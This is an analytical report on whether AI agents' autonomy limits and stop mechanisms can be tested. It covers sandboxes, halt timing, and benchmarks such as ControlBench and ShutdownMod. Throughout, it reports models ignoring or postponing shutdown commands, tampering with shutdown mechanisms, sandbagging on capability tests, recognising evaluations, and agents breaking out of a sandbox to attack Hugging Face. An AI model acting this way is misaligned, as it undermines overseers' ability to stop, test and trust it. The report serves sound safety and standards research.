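People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so developers have begun to use AI systems as overseers. This could let testers examine far more behaviour, but part of the evidence then comes from a system that itself needs testing. The general field is called scalable oversight, and it covers methods for weaker overseers, human or AI, to supervise more capable systems. Casper and Mindermann warn, unusually for a research agenda, that such methods are not uniquely valuable for safety, because developers could also use them to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

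Interactions between agents also make behaviour harder to predict. A self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which drive somewhat differently. Testing the car alone or among human drivers would miss the problem. OpenAI's agents jointly attacked Hugging Face in the same month that the new Consensus appeared, two months after its contributors had met. It is hard to see how testing one agent at a time could have predicted the attack. Having several agents also makes the requirement harder to state, because somebody has to decide whether "halt" covers another company's agent acting on a request from the first agent.

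### Thresholds and access

Research alone can't set a risk threshold, because a threshold is partly a decision about how much risk to accept. Researchers can estimate how often an agent ignores a stop command, but a bank, a regulator or a legislature has to decide what rate is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for pre-release checks on how much risk a developer has decided to accept.

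A summary of twelve companies' safety frameworks shows that they are far from setting a test of whether a model can be stopped. Most of the companies set tiers according to what a model can do, such as help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. xAI and Naver name loss of control as a risk they cover, but neither company's entry in the summary includes an acceptable failure rate for stop commands. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to determine how well those safeguards have to work.

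A committee could already choose an acceptable failure rate for stop commands. The scientific problem is measuring whether a system meets that rate, and whether two laboratories would get the same answer. Tegmark and colleagues argue that better measurement would allow more precise thresholds and reduce the need for large safety margins. Without precise measurement, a committee has to set a stricter threshold than it would otherwise need.

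The agendas are most optimistic about the problem of access. Ideally, the developer's model would stay secret from the evaluator, and the evaluator's exact tests would stay secret from the developer. Casper and Mindermann think secure auditing arrangements are feasible. They say the remaining work is to decide what level of access each kind of evaluation needs and then to build the systems efficiently. Lack of access still blocks testing in practice, as the case of the bank's agent showed, but a standards committee can work on the problem without waiting for a new discovery.

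### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The treatment of evaluation awareness has changed most. The 2025 Consensus mentions it in a discussion of agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, noting that a system may behave differently if it infers that it is in a simulation. Tegmark and colleagues added in parentheses that researchers had already observed this in existing systems. In 2026 it has its own heading in the chapter on risk assessment, and Casper and Mindermann treat it as a practical obstacle for people who run tests. They cite Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

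Bengio and colleagues report the same trend independently of the May 2026 meeting. They write that reliable safety testing before release has become harder since January 2025 because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Researchers had also discussed AI-run oversight mainly as a technique for future systems, but it now helps produce the evidence about present ones. The 2025 edition covered the technique under the "AGI and ASI control problem", the question of how to control systems as capable as people or far more so. By 2026, according to Casper and Mindermann, developers were using their internal models throughout their organisations, including for safety evaluation and oversight, and this was already making it harder for companies to understand how their own oversight worked.

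The most visible change in the 2026 edition of the Consensus is that it adds societal resilience as a fourth area, alongside risk assessment, development and control. Societal resilience means society's ability to prepare for AI failures and recover from them. In 2025 it got one paragraph at the end of the control chapter. Casper and Mindermann explain that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents show that prevention is not enough. The new edition also moves monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, such as who uses which models and chips, from the control chapter to the resilience area.

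That chapter became much thinner as a result, and some of what it lost had nothing to do with resilience. The 2025 edition had separate headings for four subjects at the centre of controllability:

- off-switches, which shut a system down;
- override protocols, which replace a harmful system or output with a safe one;
- corrigibility, the property that a powerful agent lets an authorised user change its goals or shut it down;
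- containment, which keeps a risky system from getting out and outsiders from getting in.

None of these problems has its own heading in the main report of 2026. The chapter's stated scope is still "control, monitoring and intervention", but its sections cover hardware that attests to what is running, monitoring of systems, chains of thought, oversight by AI, and non-agentic systems that could block an agent's unsafe actions. The policy note refers readers to this chapter for the ability to intervene while an agent is running. Although the chapter has a good deal on detecting problems, it contains little on how to stop them.

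Tegmark and colleagues, in their discussion of override protocols, had called for a numerical measure of how much a system is under the meaningful control of human operators. The 2026 main report doesn't repeat this request, an especially unfortunate omission because such a measure is close to what a standard for controllability needs. Metrology, the science of measurement, also no longer has its own section, although standards bodies depend on it more than on most of the other subjects.

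Stopping agents remains a topic in the 2026 edition's companion report on managing the risks of agents, which includes interruptibility among its ten principles. On a charitable reading, the contributors now see stopping agents mainly as a practical matter. The 2025 text partly supports this reading, since its main concern about ordinary off-switches was how to implement and integrate reliable mechanisms.

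But corrigibility was a different kind of problem. Tegmark and colleagues considered it theoretically difficult to ensure that an agent has no incentive to resist shutdown, and nothing in the 2026 main report suggests that anyone has solved this. Casper and Mindermann even list shutdown resistance among the behaviours researchers should track as early signs of loss of control. So the removal of a heading is poor evidence that a problem has gone away. It may only mean that a report of fixed scope needed space for cyberattacks, abusive images and the other incidents of the past year.

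Two lines of research that might have supplied strong evidence were received less favourably in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025, systems with guaranteed safety by design had their own section, with three research programmes. In 2026, they share a shorter section on quantitative verification, which opens with the statement that current methods are neither common nor practical for frontier systems. Interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, had seemed in 2025 to offer a unique view of what happens inside a model. Casper and Mindermann now consider it unclear whether interpretability has unique practical value, although some developers have started to use it in their evaluations.

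Multi-agent behaviour, by contrast, got more space in the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition discussed it mainly under robustness testing. The 2026 edition revises that passage and has sections on trustworthy interaction between agents and on the infrastructure and institutions that agents will need. More agents now deal with each other on behalf of different people, so the extra space probably reflects the market as much as the science. Researchers have learned to make agents cooperate in simpler simulated settings, according to Casper and Mindermann, but nobody has yet applied those techniques to frontier systems.

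### Problems of science and problems of adoption

Some of the problems in the 2026 Consensus would shrink quickly if every developer used the best existing methods, and a standard can help by making those methods compulsory. Wider use of existing methods would leave the other problems unchanged, so standard-setters can do little about them except wait or set a weaker requirement.

Casper and Mindermann are clearest about child safety, where they describe the science as comparatively mature and name standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove as the binding constraint. Such safeguards are still partly a scientific problem, because anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and modify them. For tools that identify AI-generated images and text, Casper and Mindermann consider standardisation and integration into applications the largest barrier. These tools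 can be useful despite being imperfect, as fingerprints are in forensic science.

Identifying agents is more relevant to controllability, and Casper and Mindermann see the strongest convergence there on a technical solution, which is to give each agent its own credentials. Adoption is uneven, and some popular agent systems ignore even robots.txt, a long-established file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should not access. Methods for detecting and remedying an agent's harmful behaviour are less mature, and most monitoring tools work only inside a single system.

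Applied to the eight problems in the table, the same question gives a mixed answer:

| If developers adopted today's best methods | Problems |
|---|---|
| Most of the problem would go | Secure access for outsiders |
| Part of it would go | Risk thresholds, reliable monitoring |
| Little would change | Test validity, worst-case estimates, trustworthy AI overseers, quantitative guarantees, multi-agent behaviour |

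Monitoring falls between routine work and open research. Careful routine monitoring would catch many ordinary failures, but catching an agent that tries to avoid detection would still be a research problem. Where thresholds fall depends on their purpose. Setting a limit on how long an ordinary halt may take is mostly a matter of making a decision, but setting a limit on the risk of losing control of a system would require measurements that nobody can yet make.

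Casper and Mindermann put considerable blame on the failure to adopt existing safety methods, which is notable because many contributors to their text come from AI companies. Developers would benefit if everyone regarded safety as a scientific problem, because nobody can blame a company for failing to use a method that doesn't exist. Casper and Mindermann write that established techniques such as monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, could probably have prevented some recent incidents. In their conclusion, they deny that scientific progress is sufficient for managing risk, "or even the main bottleneck". They add that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives were not enough to make companies do it.

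Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view. Of the ten challenges they describe for policymakers, only three are gaps in scientific understanding. The rest concern market incentives, slow or poorly coordinated institutions, and information that developers keep to themselves. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and the people an AI system harms are often not the ones who paid for it. Better tests would not change those incentives, but they might make it easier for a regulator to change them.

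Wider adoption would do little to solve the other five problems, which include most of the problems of prediction. A developer could adopt every practice in the companion report and still be unable to say how often its agent would ignore a stop command on a task that nobody had tried. The general statement about bottlenecks is therefore too optimistic for a requirement as narrow as the bank's halt. Casper and Mindermann are writing about AI risk as a whole, which includes many harms that simpler measures could prevent.

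The two kinds of problem also depend on each other. Researchers can only tell whether a test is valid by comparing its results with what happens in use, and developers hold most of the records of use. Casper and Mindermann ask policymakers to establish reporting requirements for this reason, and Bengio and colleagues say that learning how robust safeguards are requires access to real deployment data. A laboratory might find that an agent halts on 999 of 1,000 stop commands, but nobody outside can learn whether it does as well when a bank uses it unless the developer and the bank share their logs.

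## Can autonomy limits and stop mechanisms be tested today?

Engineers can already test much of what limits and stops the bank's agent, because it is ordinary software running outside the model. They can check whether the agent can reach a forbidden file and measure how long its processes take to end. They have weaker tests for whether the model complies when told to stop, whether human approval catches bad actions, and whether a group of agents stays under control.

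Four of the ten principles in the 2026 Singapore companion report bear on these questions: least privilege, runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight. Casper and Mindermann say the principles differ in maturity. Developers have more tools that work together for principles that come from established security engineering, and least privilege is the clearest example. Interruptibility is partly mature, because ending a process and revoking a password are routine but reversing an agent's actions is not. Runtime assurance uses established methods for isolating programs, but detecting that an agent's behaviour has drifted is newer. Human oversight is still developing.

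### Permissions and isolated environments

To pay a supplier, a language model writes a request to use a tool, such as the bank's payment system. The software around the model checks whether the agent has permission for the action, then carries it out or refuses. Under least privilege, the agent has only the permissions that its current task needs. For example, it can't send money while it reads invoices. When it starts a payment batch, it gets access to that batch until the batch is finished.

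Permissions are much easier to test than a model's behaviour because every request has to pass the same check, whatever the model has learned. Without relying on the model, a tester can send thousands of forbidden requests to the software that runs this check and record how many it refuses. She should also record how many permitted requests it refuses.

The newer part of least privilege is changing an agent's permissions from task to task. Casper and Mindermann cite Google's view that permissions should follow the agent's task and the user's current intent. Software can check whether an account may send payments but not what a user intends, so testing this part requires people to judge which permissions were appropriate in each case.

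Permissions work best together with a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's programs away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's engineers argue that a sandbox must restrict both files and network connections, because a compromised agent can use open access to one to escape the limits on the other. OpenAI's Codex coding agents start without network access and can edit files only in their current workspace. A tester can check these limits by trying to open a file or connection outside the sandbox and recording whether the attempt succeeds. Many users run agents without a sandbox. Huawei Cloud warned that the open-source agent OpenClaw then has all of its user's permissions, so anyone who takes over the agent controls the whole machine.

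Isolation tests cover only the routes that testers think of. OpenAI's isolation of its agents failed in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Perez cites a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board of their own. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the exercise, so the incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents break out. It is better evidence about the sandbox, because a sandbox should contain a model however the model behaves.

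### Approval checkpoints

At an approval checkpoint, the software shows a person the agent's proposed action and carries it out only if the person approves. OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool request.

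The checkpoint itself is as easy to test as a permission. A tester can record whether any listed action went ahead without approval, and whether the action carried out was the one the person saw. Neither result shows whether the person reviewed the request properly before approving it.

### A stop mechanism outside the agent

Casper and Mindermann recommend that developers build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the system on which it runs. A full stop of the bank's agent might work like this:

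1. An authorised operator sends a command to control software that the agent has no permission to change.
2. The control software refuses further tool requests from the agent and its sub-agents.
3. It revokes their passwords and keys, so that anything running elsewhere loses access too.
4. It ends their processes and cancels the jobs they have started on other machines.
5. It undoes whatever it can and lists the rest for someone to deal with.

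The bank may want the current batch to finish before step 4. Perez makes a similar point about process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release the operators were trying to prevent.

Operators also need milder options than shutting an agent down. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework includes a "containment ladder" that starts with slowing the agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can redirect it without ending the task. Each option needs its own test, because software that can end a process cleanly may still fail to slow it down.

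A tester can time the full stop. Suppose the operator sends the command at time t₀, and the agent, its sub-agents and all their jobs take their last actions at times t₁ to tₙ. The time to halt is

T = max(t₁, …, tₙ) − t₀.

If the agent stops after two seconds, its three sub-agents after three, and a job on a rented server after forty, then T is forty seconds. The bank's agent has missed its five-second limit, even though its own process stopped in time. The tester would also record the completeness of the halt, here four of five activities within the limit, and name any sub-agent still running when the test ends. She would then record what share of the agent's unfinished or unwanted actions the software reversed, and how long that took.

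The list of what the agent started should come from the control software or the cloud provider, because the agent's own list could leave something out.

Steps 2 to 4 mostly use standard tools. Step 5 is less mature, although Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group actions so that software can reverse them together. Routine clean-up also has gaps. Casper and Mindermann leave to future work the question of how to retire agents, including how to revoke their credentials and end their sub-agents and background tasks.

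Developers' commitments to stop mechanisms are uneven. OpenAI says in its guidance on agents that an agent should be unable to block a user's attempt to shut it down. But Perez found no frontier developer whose safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

### Measuring whether the model yields

An external stop mechanism can fail, and a capable agent may find a way around it, so it also matters whether the model would stop when told to, without being forced. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that it would. Whatever its goal, an agent can usually achieve more of it by continuing to run. Perez draws on work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a system trained by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them or even to seek them. Only some training algorithms can be made safe in this respect. The philosopher Elliott Thornley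 proved that agents satisfying fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when this hinders their other goals. These results concern idealised agents, and it takes experiments to find out how far they apply to language models.

Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 high-risk tasks for agents, divided equally among six categories, such as gathering information about internal systems or keeping unauthorised access to them. Language models generated and filtered candidate tasks, then people revised them and made the final selection. Each task has an objective, a safety or control condition, a forbidden behaviour, and a criterion for judging the result. The agent fails if it completes the forbidden behaviour, or makes material progress towards it, despite the condition.

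Li and colleagues ran OpenClaw on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The plain agent failed on 63 percent of the tasks. Publicly available safety add-ons reduced this to 58 percent, and a system that selected such add-ons automatically reduced it to 59 percent. All three versions failed on at least 90 percent of the tasks that involved gathering internal information.

The high failure rate is more convincing than the small improvements. With 900 tasks, sampling error alone gives each overall figure a margin of about three percentage points either way. The plain agent also ran with a longer time limit and more retries than the other two, which might account for part of the difference. Another AI model scored every session, so any systematic scoring errors would affect all three figures.

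It is also unclear how well ControlBench tests whether agents stop when told to. The examples that Li and colleagues print are dangerous requests disguised as routine work, and none shows an operator telling the agent to stop. An agent that complies with such a request has failed to refuse, which is a different failure from ignoring a stop command. The benchmark includes stop signals among its control conditions, but its overall score combines them with permission limits and general safety rules. It doesn't measure how long an agent takes to halt.

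In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test stop commands much more directly. They cut off a recording of an agent's work on a programming task partway through, insert a shutdown request, and record the model's next response. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. They test seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six versions of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

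The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, two programming benchmarks. On SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, the rate was 1.4 percent. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, did worst, failing in 11.7 percent of tests on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on all three.

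Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and still carried on. A common explanation was that the task was nearly finished. A warning that the agent had almost used up its budget sometimes backfired, because the model took it as a reason to hurry. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model just issued the next command without any formal refusal or postponement, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

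The signature check greatly reduced failures. In an earlier version of the experiment without it, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 47.5 percent, and Fable 5's was 23 percent instead of zero. These failures aren't necessarily disobedience, since a model can't tell whether an unsigned request comes from an operator or an intruder. When Biyani and colleagues sent the models unauthorised shutdown requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for only one. The bank's contract would therefore need two failure rates, one for genuine commands the agent ignores and one for fake commands it obeys.

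Four of the seven models never failed on the SWE-chat conversations, in 3,000 tests each. By the earlier calculation, 3,000 trials without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a thousand, but only if the trials were independent. Here, each of the same 50 conversations supplied 60 of a model's tests. If a model always behaved the same way within a conversation, there would effectively be only 50 trials, enough to support a failure rate below about 6 percent. The bound these tests support is probably between these two limits. Adding more conversations would strengthen the result more than interrupting the same ones more often.

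Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and recorded only the models' responses. They measured whether a model agreed to stop, so their results can't show how long a real process would take to end or whether its sub-agents would end too. An agent that prevented its operator from sending the request would also get a perfect score on their test. Other researchers have found that some models will tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

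ControlBench's 63 percent failure rate and the low single-digit rate in *ShutdownMod* can both be right, because the experiments used different models and tasks. The ControlBench tasks are meant to draw the agent into forbidden behaviour, while *ShutdownMod* interrupts ordinary programming with a clear request. A standard would therefore have to specify both the tasks and how hard the tester should try to make the agent fail.

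### Approval fatigue and graduated autonomy

People stop reading confirmation requests when they see too many of them. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have described this approval fatigue to the US government as a central weakness of human oversight. Researchers at Google DeepMind warn that an attacker could exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

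Approval fatigue is hard to reproduce in a test. If a clerk approves 200 payments a day and one in a thousand is wrong, he sees an error about once a week. A tester could get a quick result by planting ten errors in one afternoon, but finding them is likely to keep the clerk alert. To measure his ordinary attention, the tester would have to plant errors about as rarely as they occur in practice, which could take months.

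Counting approvals doesn't help much either. Casper and Mindermann cite an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be supervising differently, or only catching the problems they happen to notice. To tell which, a tester would have to know what problems they missed.

Microsoft has suggested sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Several other developers favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs less approval as it shows it is reliable. Amazon Web Services also wants systems to reduce an agent's autonomy automatically when they detect a security problem. Testers can easily check this by simulating a security problem and seeing whether the agent's permissions change.

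Deciding when to give an agent more autonomy is much harder. If the clerk has checked 500 payments and found no errors, the bank can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.6 percent of payments are wrong, assuming the payments are independent and the clerk would have noticed any error. At 200 payments a day, that still allows for about one wrong payment every day. The agent's record also covers only supervised work and the kinds of payment it has handled so far.

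### Actions that nobody can undo

In the companion report, interruptibility includes reversing an agent's actions where possible, but some actions cannot be reversed. For example, the bank can ask a supplier to return a payment, but the supplier may refuse or may have gone bankrupt.

A tester can safely measure reversal only in a simulated environment, where every action is reversible by design. She can test whether the undo software restores a database, but not whether a real supplier would return the money. For irreversible actions, the useful tests concern what happens before the action, such as whether the permission check blocks it or the checkpoint holds it back. Perez reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of shutdown, arguing that because nobody can guarantee that an agent will stop from the inside, regulators should rely more on gates and permissions that limit what it can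 do beforehand.

### Drift in an agent's memory

An agent that remembers earlier sessions may gradually stop behaving as it did when it passed the test. Casper and Mindermann cite work at Shanghai AI Lab on agents that improve themselves through experience, where specific incidents in an agent's memory could weaken its safety training even if nobody alters the model. Runtime assurance means continuing to check, while the agent operates, that it still has the properties its testers established.

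One solution is to clear the memory. Tencent Cloud runs each session in its own virtual machine and erases the memory at the end, so the agent starts every session in a known state. This keeps a test result valid for longer, but the bank's agent would forget which suppliers had changed their account numbers. Developers who want to keep the memory can check new information before the agent stores it, save copies they can restore, and use a separate system to monitor for drift.

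A tester could run the five-second halt on a fresh agent and on copies with a week's, a month's and a year's memories. If the results got worse with more memory, the bank would know how often to clear the memory or repeat the test. If they stayed the same, that finding would cover only the memories tested, and next month's could still include an incident that changes the agent's behaviour.

This problem affects external stop mechanisms much less. An agent's memories don't affect whether the control software can end its process, as long as the agent hasn't gained new permissions or started jobs that the software doesn't track.

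### Many agents at once

The size of a stop depends on how many agents it has to reach. If each agent can start up to b sub-agents, and delegation can go d levels deep, the total number of agents is at most

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ.

If each agent can start five sub-agents and delegation can go three levels deep, a single agent can grow into a system of 156 agents, including itself. Without limits on the number of sub-agents per agent and the depth of delegation, there is no maximum, and testers can't construct a worst case. Anthropic's framework for managed agents limits the depth of delegation and the number of agents that can run at once. Engineers can test both limits today by trying to exceed them.

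Testing how the agents affect each other is much harder. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and discusses the German retail petrol market as a case of algorithmic collusion. Each pricing program might stay within every limit its owner sets while the programs together keep prices high. Similarly, each of the bank's agents might stop on command, but when one stops, another that has not received the command might pick up the unfinished work.

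Testing every combination of agents is infeasible. Ten kinds of agent form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before varying the tasks or the order of events. The order matters because, as OpenAI has argued, incidents may come from a particular sequence of tool requests without any single component failing. Companies may also be unwilling to let competitors test agents against their own. Casper and Mindermann describe multi-agent stability as one of the newest principles in the field and its governance as a pressing challenge.

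The evidence from these tests is also limited because the controls in the companion report are for agents that malfunction, or that someone has compromised or misused. Casper and Mindermann explicitly leave out agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue goals that nobody intended. Such an agent might comply with every stop command in testing because stopping didn't interfere with its goals.

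### Building systems that are easier to test

Developers could build systems that are easier to test instead of developing better tests for highly capable agents. One proposal is to restrict a system's autonomy, its generality or its intelligence in certain domains. Casper and Mindermann cite research that found verification becomes harder as agents become more autonomous, effective and general, and as their goals become more complex.

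Each restriction would simplify testing the bank's agent in a different way. A less autonomous agent might prepare payments but be unable to send them, so halting it could never leave a batch half paid. A less general agent might handle only invoices, so testers could sample most of the situations it would meet and perhaps even list its states, as ISO/IEC TS 8200 requires. An agent that was less intelligent in one domain might know a great deal about accounting but too little about computer security to get around its stop mechanism.

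Some of these restrictions hold better than others. An operator can limit a very capable model's autonomy by withholding permissions, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, treats autonomy and control separately from technical capabilities. But the model still has the capability if the sandbox fails, as OpenAI's did. A model that never had the capability would be less dangerous outside the sandbox, but it is harder to build, since general-purpose training gives a model many skills at once and a tester would have to establish that a skill was really missing. A further step would be to build systems that have no goals of their own, which could serve as guardrails for more capable agents.

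The main objection is that restricted systems may be less competitive. A company whose invoice agent always waits for approval could lose customers to one whose agent does the whole job and answers the supplier's emails too. Li and colleagues concede that control has drawbacks, including unnecessary refusals and interruptions, and accept that maximum flexibility may be reasonable where the risks are low. They argue that in high-risk settings, losing control may be worse than an occasional interruption.

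There is some commercial pressure in the other direction. According to Casper and Mindermann, doubts about the reliability and security of agents are already holding back their adoption, so some customers might prefer a narrower system with better evidence behind it. How much they would lose by accepting the restriction depends on the work. The bank would lose little if a clerk released each batch of payments, but a software company that wants an agent to work overnight would lose most of the benefit if someone had to stay awake to approve its actions.

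## Do test results predict behaviour outside the test?

A bank that tests its payments agent in March wants to know how the agent will behave in June, on invoices nobody has seen yet. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Casper and Mindermann) describes the gap between test results and real-world behaviour as a persistent problem. The problem has become worse because models have learned to recognise tests.

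*Measuring what Matters* (2025) says that formal checks of test validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure, began in psychology. Psychologists needed tests for things, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. An agent's readiness to stop is similar, since a tester sees only how the agent reacted on particular occasions. She also has to check that her tasks cover every important part of what she wants to measure, which psychologists call content validity. If she halted the agent only while it was reading invoices, she would miss more awkward moments, such as halfway through a batch of payments.

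### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a system can do, and a propensity test measures how often it does so without being asked. In a capability test, the tester might order the bank's agent to disable its stop mechanism and see whether it succeeds. In a propensity test, she would give the agent ordinary invoices, leave the stop mechanism accessible, and record whether the agent interferes with it when a stop command arrives.

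Capability tests depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers may supply tools, remove trained refusals, reword the prompt or allow more attempts. Refusals can also spoil propensity tests, because a refusal doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had accepted the task. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 refused many of the tasks meant to show whether they would sabotage research. The older Opus 4.1 refused far fewer.

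A model may also deliberately score below its ability on a test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

The best result a tester gets from a model is therefore only a lower bound on its ability, just as the worst behaviour she finds is only a lower bound on how badly it can behave. If the most effective of ten prompts gets the agent past its stop mechanism in 20 percent of attempts, an eleventh might succeed more often, and a prompt that fails can't lower the figure. Outsiders often find more effective prompts than the testers did. In a 2025 competition that Casper and Mindermann cite, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

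Testers can get closer to a model's worst-case behaviour by attacking it internally, which means altering its weights or internal activity. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared internal attacks with ordinary attacks through prompts. The success of some internal attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had held back. A tester could therefore use an internal attack to estimate how a model would fare against prompts that nobody has invented yet.

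### How much a clean record is worth

Propensity tests allow a more exact statement, at least on paper. The earlier calculation for the five-second halt works for any number n of independent runs without a failure. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate p comes from setting the chance of such a record to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 runs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and a claim of "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000. At five minutes each, 30,000 runs would take more than three months one after another, though a tester can do many at once. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 47,000 runs to make the same claim.

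Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test record with no failures should change our estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent. After 520 trials (the size of one public benchmark) without a failure, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50 percent to about 7 percent. But if the two possible rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same record lowers it only to about 44 percent. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

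Repeating each task also matters, because language models can respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B by giving it each prompt 20 times under varying settings. A single run agreed with the majority verdict 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt.

Nobody can run a million tests before every release, yet a popular system may receive a million requests in a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to extrapolate from a smaller sample. For each query, a tester estimates the probability that the model will produce the bad output. Let Q(n) be the highest such probability she should expect to meet among n queries. The method assumes that, for large n,

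−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−a),

and fits the constants a and c to the test data. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The hundredfold increase in queries has cut −log Q by a third. If another hundredfold increase does the same, the riskiest of a million queries will have a chance of about 1 in 460. A test of 10,000 queries would have made the model look far safer than it is. The forecast depends on the pattern continuing, and it can fail if the test set is too small to show how the extremes behave.

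### When the test tasks are the wrong ones

The 3/n bound covers only sampling error. Kaur sets two further conditions. The test inputs must represent those the model receives in use, and passing must reflect a real property of the model rather than just an ability to pass tests.

Suppose the tester uses only domestic payments, but 5 percent of the bank's payments go abroad, and the agent ignores the stop command during 40 percent of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2 percent, twice the upper bound that 300 clean runs seemed to establish. Running 30,000 domestic payments would make her more confident that the rate is low, but it still wouldn't test any payments that go abroad.

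Kaur's other condition can fail even when the agent has done everything right so far. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent would have scored perfectly on any number of tests on the original levels.

OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed that its commercial model GPT-4o flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Casper and Mindermann also cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) for a consistent gap between how capable agents appear in benchmarks and what they can reliably do in real tasks.

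### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make test results unreliable even if the tester has chosen the right tasks. Suppose an agent recognises 90 percent of tests and always obeys stop commands in those. Only about 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs are then evidence of its behaviour in use, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the agent recognises every test, extra runs add no such evidence. Kaur argues in terms of information that once a model has adopted a single policy for tests, all the results together can reveal no more than that policy does.

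*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Only acting on it directly distorts a test result, but this is also the hardest to measure, so most of the evidence concerns the other two.

Researchers began by reading what models write in their chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer. In Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs. Anthropic reported in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Apollo judged its 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 unreliable as evidence of alignment because the model made such remarks, which doesn't mean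 that Apollo found the model misaligned.

Counting how often models mention being tested underestimates how often they recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, yet don't obviously behave as though they were unaware. They therefore showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them directly, in a series of questions, where each came from. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

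The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Each company's newest closed model scored higher than that company's older ones. OpenAI's closed models rose from 0.78 to 0.83 over three releases.

The exact scores are less reliable than the trend, because they depend on the choice of transcripts. Every model rated conversations with Claude as more lifelike than those with other companies' models, and differences between the models taking part accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings of real conversations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on recognition, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

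*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for signs that they recognise tests. In each of the six models studied, a simple classifier could use internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

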